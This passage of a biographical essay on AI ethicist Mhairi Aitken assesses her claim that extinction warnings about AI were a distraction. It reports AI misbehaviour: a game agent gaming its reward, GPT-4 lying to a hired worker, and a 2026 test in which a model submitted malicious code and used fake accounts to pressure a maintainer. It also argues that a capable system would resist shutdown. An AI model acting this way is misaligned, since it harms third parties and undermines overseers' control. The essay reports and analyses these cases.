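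Aitken continued to present the children's demands to other audiences, including technology and media professionals at the SXSW London festival that June. She argued in a statement about the generative AI study that children's experiences of the technology differ significantly from adults'. The survey and the workshops support this claim reasonably well.

### After the Turing

Aitken no longer works at the Turing. Salve Regina University's *Examining the impacts of artificial intelligence on children with Mhairi Aitken* (2025) still introduced her as Senior Ethics Fellow in a programme broadcast at the end of August 2025. On 10 April 2026, The Independent wrote that she "used to work" there. Neither source gives a leaving date, and the broadcast may have used an earlier recording.

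The institute was changing direction over the same period. In October, Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, reported that the institute's new research programme would focus mainly on defence, national security, health and the environment. This followed a string of resignations and a call for change from Peter Kyle, the former Science and Technology Secretary. No source connects Aitken's departure with these events.

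She is now a co-founder and director of Our AI Collective, a community interest company (a British company that must serve a public benefit). CorpSignals' *Our Ai Collective Cic* dates the company's registration in Scotland to 17 September 2025, within weeks of the broadcast. Steph Wright, from the Scottish project, is another co-founder. Aitken also remains a Visiting Senior Lecturer at Queen Mary.

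The company runs public discussions, community-led research, and education about AI. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Our AI Collective* describes it as seeking to "challenge profit-driven systems" and to question the idea that technology develops inevitably. This position is more openly political than those of Aitken's earlier employers. People who come to the company's discussions may already share its outlook, so it will need to show that those who like commercial AI can say so and affect the result.

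Children remain one of her subjects. In the April article she saw "really exciting possibilities" in using generative AI to adapt lessons to each child, and advised parents to join their children in checking its answers against other sources. She was most worried about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, because occasional use can turn into dependency and the chatbot may agree with a child's harmful thoughts instead of directing the child to professional help. She also urged parents to talk to their children early about fake sexual images, which classmates can now make from an ordinary photograph, and to make clear that a child who is targeted is not to blame.

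## Public statements on AI risk and the AI industry

Aitken has made many media appearances, including one in April 2026 in which she gave advice to parents. According to Advertising Week, she has appeared on programmes including BBC Two's *Politics Live* and Radio 4's *Today* and *Woman's Hour*, as well as on Radio 5 Live. She has also written for the press, spoken at technology festivals and performed comedy about her research.

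Aitken regularly performs at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in the Cabaret of Dangerous Ideas, a comedian-hosted series in which academics present an argument to a paying audience. A recording from the University of Edinburgh (2018) previews *Dr Google will see you now*, a show from her last year at the university. By August 2022 her subject was AI. LSE's *Cabaret of Dangerous Ideas* (2022) advertised a show in which she asked whether people should worry more about killer robots or social media algorithms. The Stand's *Will Killer Robots Save Humanity?* (2022) advertised an hour-long show six days later that added spying fridges to the choice. She has also performed in stand-up clubs and at the Glasgow International Comedy Festival.

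Comedy probably reaches people who would never volunteer for a day-long workshop, though it gives them less of a say. In her 2022 shows, Aitken was already contrasting science fiction with everyday AI, months before ChatGPT appeared and before warnings of human extinction became front-page news.

### The argument of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with the influential AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They were concerned about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

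Aitken was one of ten researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. She called the warnings "a very dangerous distraction" at a time when governments were working out how to regulate AI. In New Scientist in June 2023, she wrote that the claims were scary because of their effect on the debate, "not because they are true". She gave her fullest account in an undated interview with ML Conference that mentions Sam Altman's tour of Europe in the early summer of 2023. A shorter interview, *Mhairi Aitken in seven*, appeared in the October 2023 issue of the magazine Impact and on the Research Live website that November.

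In these pieces, she argued that superintelligent AI was far-fetched and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, would never be possible. She said that talk of such AI drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, and made AI sound accountable for its actions when the companies building it should be. She also argued that describing AI as highly technical shut the public out of decisions about it.

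Her examples of present harm included biased systems that influence decisions in policing, immigration and housing, which people struggle to challenge because they cannot see how the systems work. She worried about convincing fake images and voices in politics. She also thought people paid too little attention to how companies develop AI, and gave the example of workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour identifying harmful content. That January, Time magazine had reported that a contractor employed such workers on a project for OpenAI.

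Her later public statements have mostly concerned children. She may also have written *AI companions are not your child's friend*, a Financial Times opinion piece on the dangers of strong attachments to chatbots, but the available byline identifies the writer only as a senior ethics fellow at the Turing. Her comments on children in 2025 and 2026 do not discuss AGI, so it is unclear whether she still considers it impossible.

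### How far-fetched is it?

Aitken told ML Conference that she dismisses AGI because programs only do what people have programmed them to do and will never develop consciousness or intentions of their own. "We're not going to get to consciousness through statistics," she said. The interviewer had introduced AGI as self-conscious AI, which invited an answer about consciousness, but the usual case for existential risk does not depend on it. *AI Survival Stories*, which Cappelen wrote with the philosophers Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, reduces that case to the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity.

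The way developers train AI makes the second premise less strange. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives the example of a program trained to score points in a racing game. Its developers expected it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points. They had chosen the goal and the training method, but nobody had written that behaviour into the program. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal could do much more damage. It would also have a reason to stop people switching it off, since it could not reach its goal if they did.

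Other contributors to the Science Media Centre's collection were divided. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT, thought it prudent to treat superintelligent AI as a threat unless someone could prove it was not. This is too low a standard for calling something a threat, because hardly any disaster can be proved impossible. Tony Cohn, a computer scientist on secondment to the Turing, expected AGI eventually, though not soon, and thought planning for much more powerful systems should start at once. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained that the signatories had described no specific path to extinction, which was a fair criticism of a one-sentence statement.

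Retellings have also exaggerated some of the evidence for dangerous behaviour. Brookings repeats a well-known story in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a person to pass an online test designed to keep out bots, and claimed to be visually impaired when the person became suspicious. In this version, the researchers gave it no guidance on how to proceed. The model did invent the disability, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that when it lost track, the researchers reminded it that the worker could solve the test.

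A test in July 2026 produced stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, described it that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During the test, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

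The testers had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking and left it connected to the internet. The institute says no harm resulted, and newer models from the same company attacked less. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, but it counts against the idea that AI is safe because it does what people program it to do, since the model could evidently recognise that an action was harmful and take it anyway.

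In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Their fears are weaker evidence than test results, but they know the unreleased models better than outsiders do, and many of them stand to lose money if their employer holds a product back.

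Aitken's claim that AGI will never be possible has also become much harder to defend. As recently as July 2025, Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

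In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their position shares much of Aitken's interest in institutions and does not depend on AGI being impossible. It is less reassuring about incidents like the one in July, because a single model with internet access can do damage before most organisations have adopted it.

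Extinction remains a prediction that depends on several uncertain steps. One of them, loss of control over particular AI systems, has already happened on a small scale and is no longer "far-fetched".

### Did the warnings distract anyone?

Even a well-founded warning can crowd out other concerns. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie suggested in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that people should care about both short-term and long-term risks. Evidence is needed to establish whether they can do so in practice.

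In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm, which concerned them much more in every case.

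This is good evidence against the simplest version of Aitken's claim. However, reading a few headlines is a mild treatment compared with months of news coverage. Survey respondents can also worry about many things at once, while ministers and parliamentary committees have limited time. Aitken was most concerned about regulation, and the experiments did not measure what legislators paid attention to.

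The record of governments only partly fits Aitken's account. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, a prominent campaigner against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The UK's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits Aitken's account better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and domestic work was already addressing present harms. In February 2025 the British government announced that the AI Security Institute, which had grown out of the same concerns as the summit, would not focus on bias. By then, according to Brookings, policymakers at the Paris summit had moved away from existential risk as well.

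Funding does not seem to have disappeared either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. A severe distraction would have had the opposite effect, though the foundation may have planned the increase before the warnings spread, and one grant is little evidence about the field as a whole.

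Aitken told ML Conference that the warnings were a deliberate distraction, which technology companies promoted to avoid discussion of what they were already doing. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a similar accusation and contrasts AI executives with the tobacco companies, which fought regulation by calling for more research.

Companies certainly have reasons to prefer rules about distant dangers to rules about their current products. But the industry was on both sides, which weakens the accusation, and companies' motives are a poor guide to who is right when they can profit from either answer. Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, complained in November 2023 that speculation was crowding out more immediate problems, a view close to Aitken's. Blaise Agüera y Arcas,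 who co-wrote the article calling existential risk an illusion, was a vice president at Google.

In a talk at Thinking Digital, a technology conference, Aitken gave a less conspiratorial explanation. According to the organisers' summary, alarming stories about AI spread because they bring commercial media views and revenue. This could be true even if every scientist who signed the statement was sincere.

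### Who is responsible

Aitken's point about accountability is the strongest of the four, and it does not depend on the first being true. When people say that "AI" threatens humanity, they leave out the company that chose to build it, the managers who approved its release and the officials who allowed it. The extinction statement mentioned none of them. The day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued similarly in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks in the history of technology had come from the people in control.

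A company can be responsible for a product that it fails to control. British law makes the keeper of a dangerous wild animal liable for most of the damage it does, even if the keeper was careful, and this doesn't imply that the animal is to blame. Legislators could treat AI developers the same way. If the warnings are right, the companies bear more responsibility, because several of their leaders signed a statement about extinction and kept building the technology. Even though the model did something unexpected in the July 2026 test, one could still reasonably ask what Anthropic had done in training and why the institute had left the model connected to the internet.

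Aitken's doctoral research supports taking unlikely dangers seriously. The witness who asked "what if" questions at the wind farm inquiry wanted to know who would be responsible if an unlikely accident happened, and people who worry about AI catastrophe are often asking the same thing. Unlike the witness, some of them are very powerful, and Aitken had good reason to object to how much of the debate they took up in 2023. Her objection is a reason to include other people in the debate, but it leaves open who would be responsible for a catastrophe.

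### Letting the public in

Aitken told Research Live that nobody needs technical expertise to discuss AI, because people decide what it is for, how to design it and where to use it. Her research supports this, since non-specialists in the Scottish focus groups and primary school classes raised sensible points.

Some questions need specialists, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Whether AGI is possible is also partly a technical question, and Aitken's experience of public engagement gives her no special authority on it. The public can still decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Her argument works best for these decisions, which arise with catastrophic risks as much as with biased software.

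Her proposals are also less focused on present harms than her criticism suggests. She wanted regulators to have enough expertise to check companies' claims and anticipate what AI might do in one to five years, building on her 2022 proposal for a shared hub. She asked companies to resist the fear of missing out and develop AI more slowly. She also wanted them to consult early with the people their AI might affect, including those who never use it, and to consider what is right as well as what is legal.

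Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The letter warned of losing control of civilisation. Aitken dismissed that prospect, but she also wanted companies to slow down. Expert regulators would be equally useful to both sides. Aitken's most distinctive remedy is to involve affected communities. It is also the hardest to apply to a danger that could affect everyone, because no workshop can represent all of humanity and most of the companies concerned are in one country.
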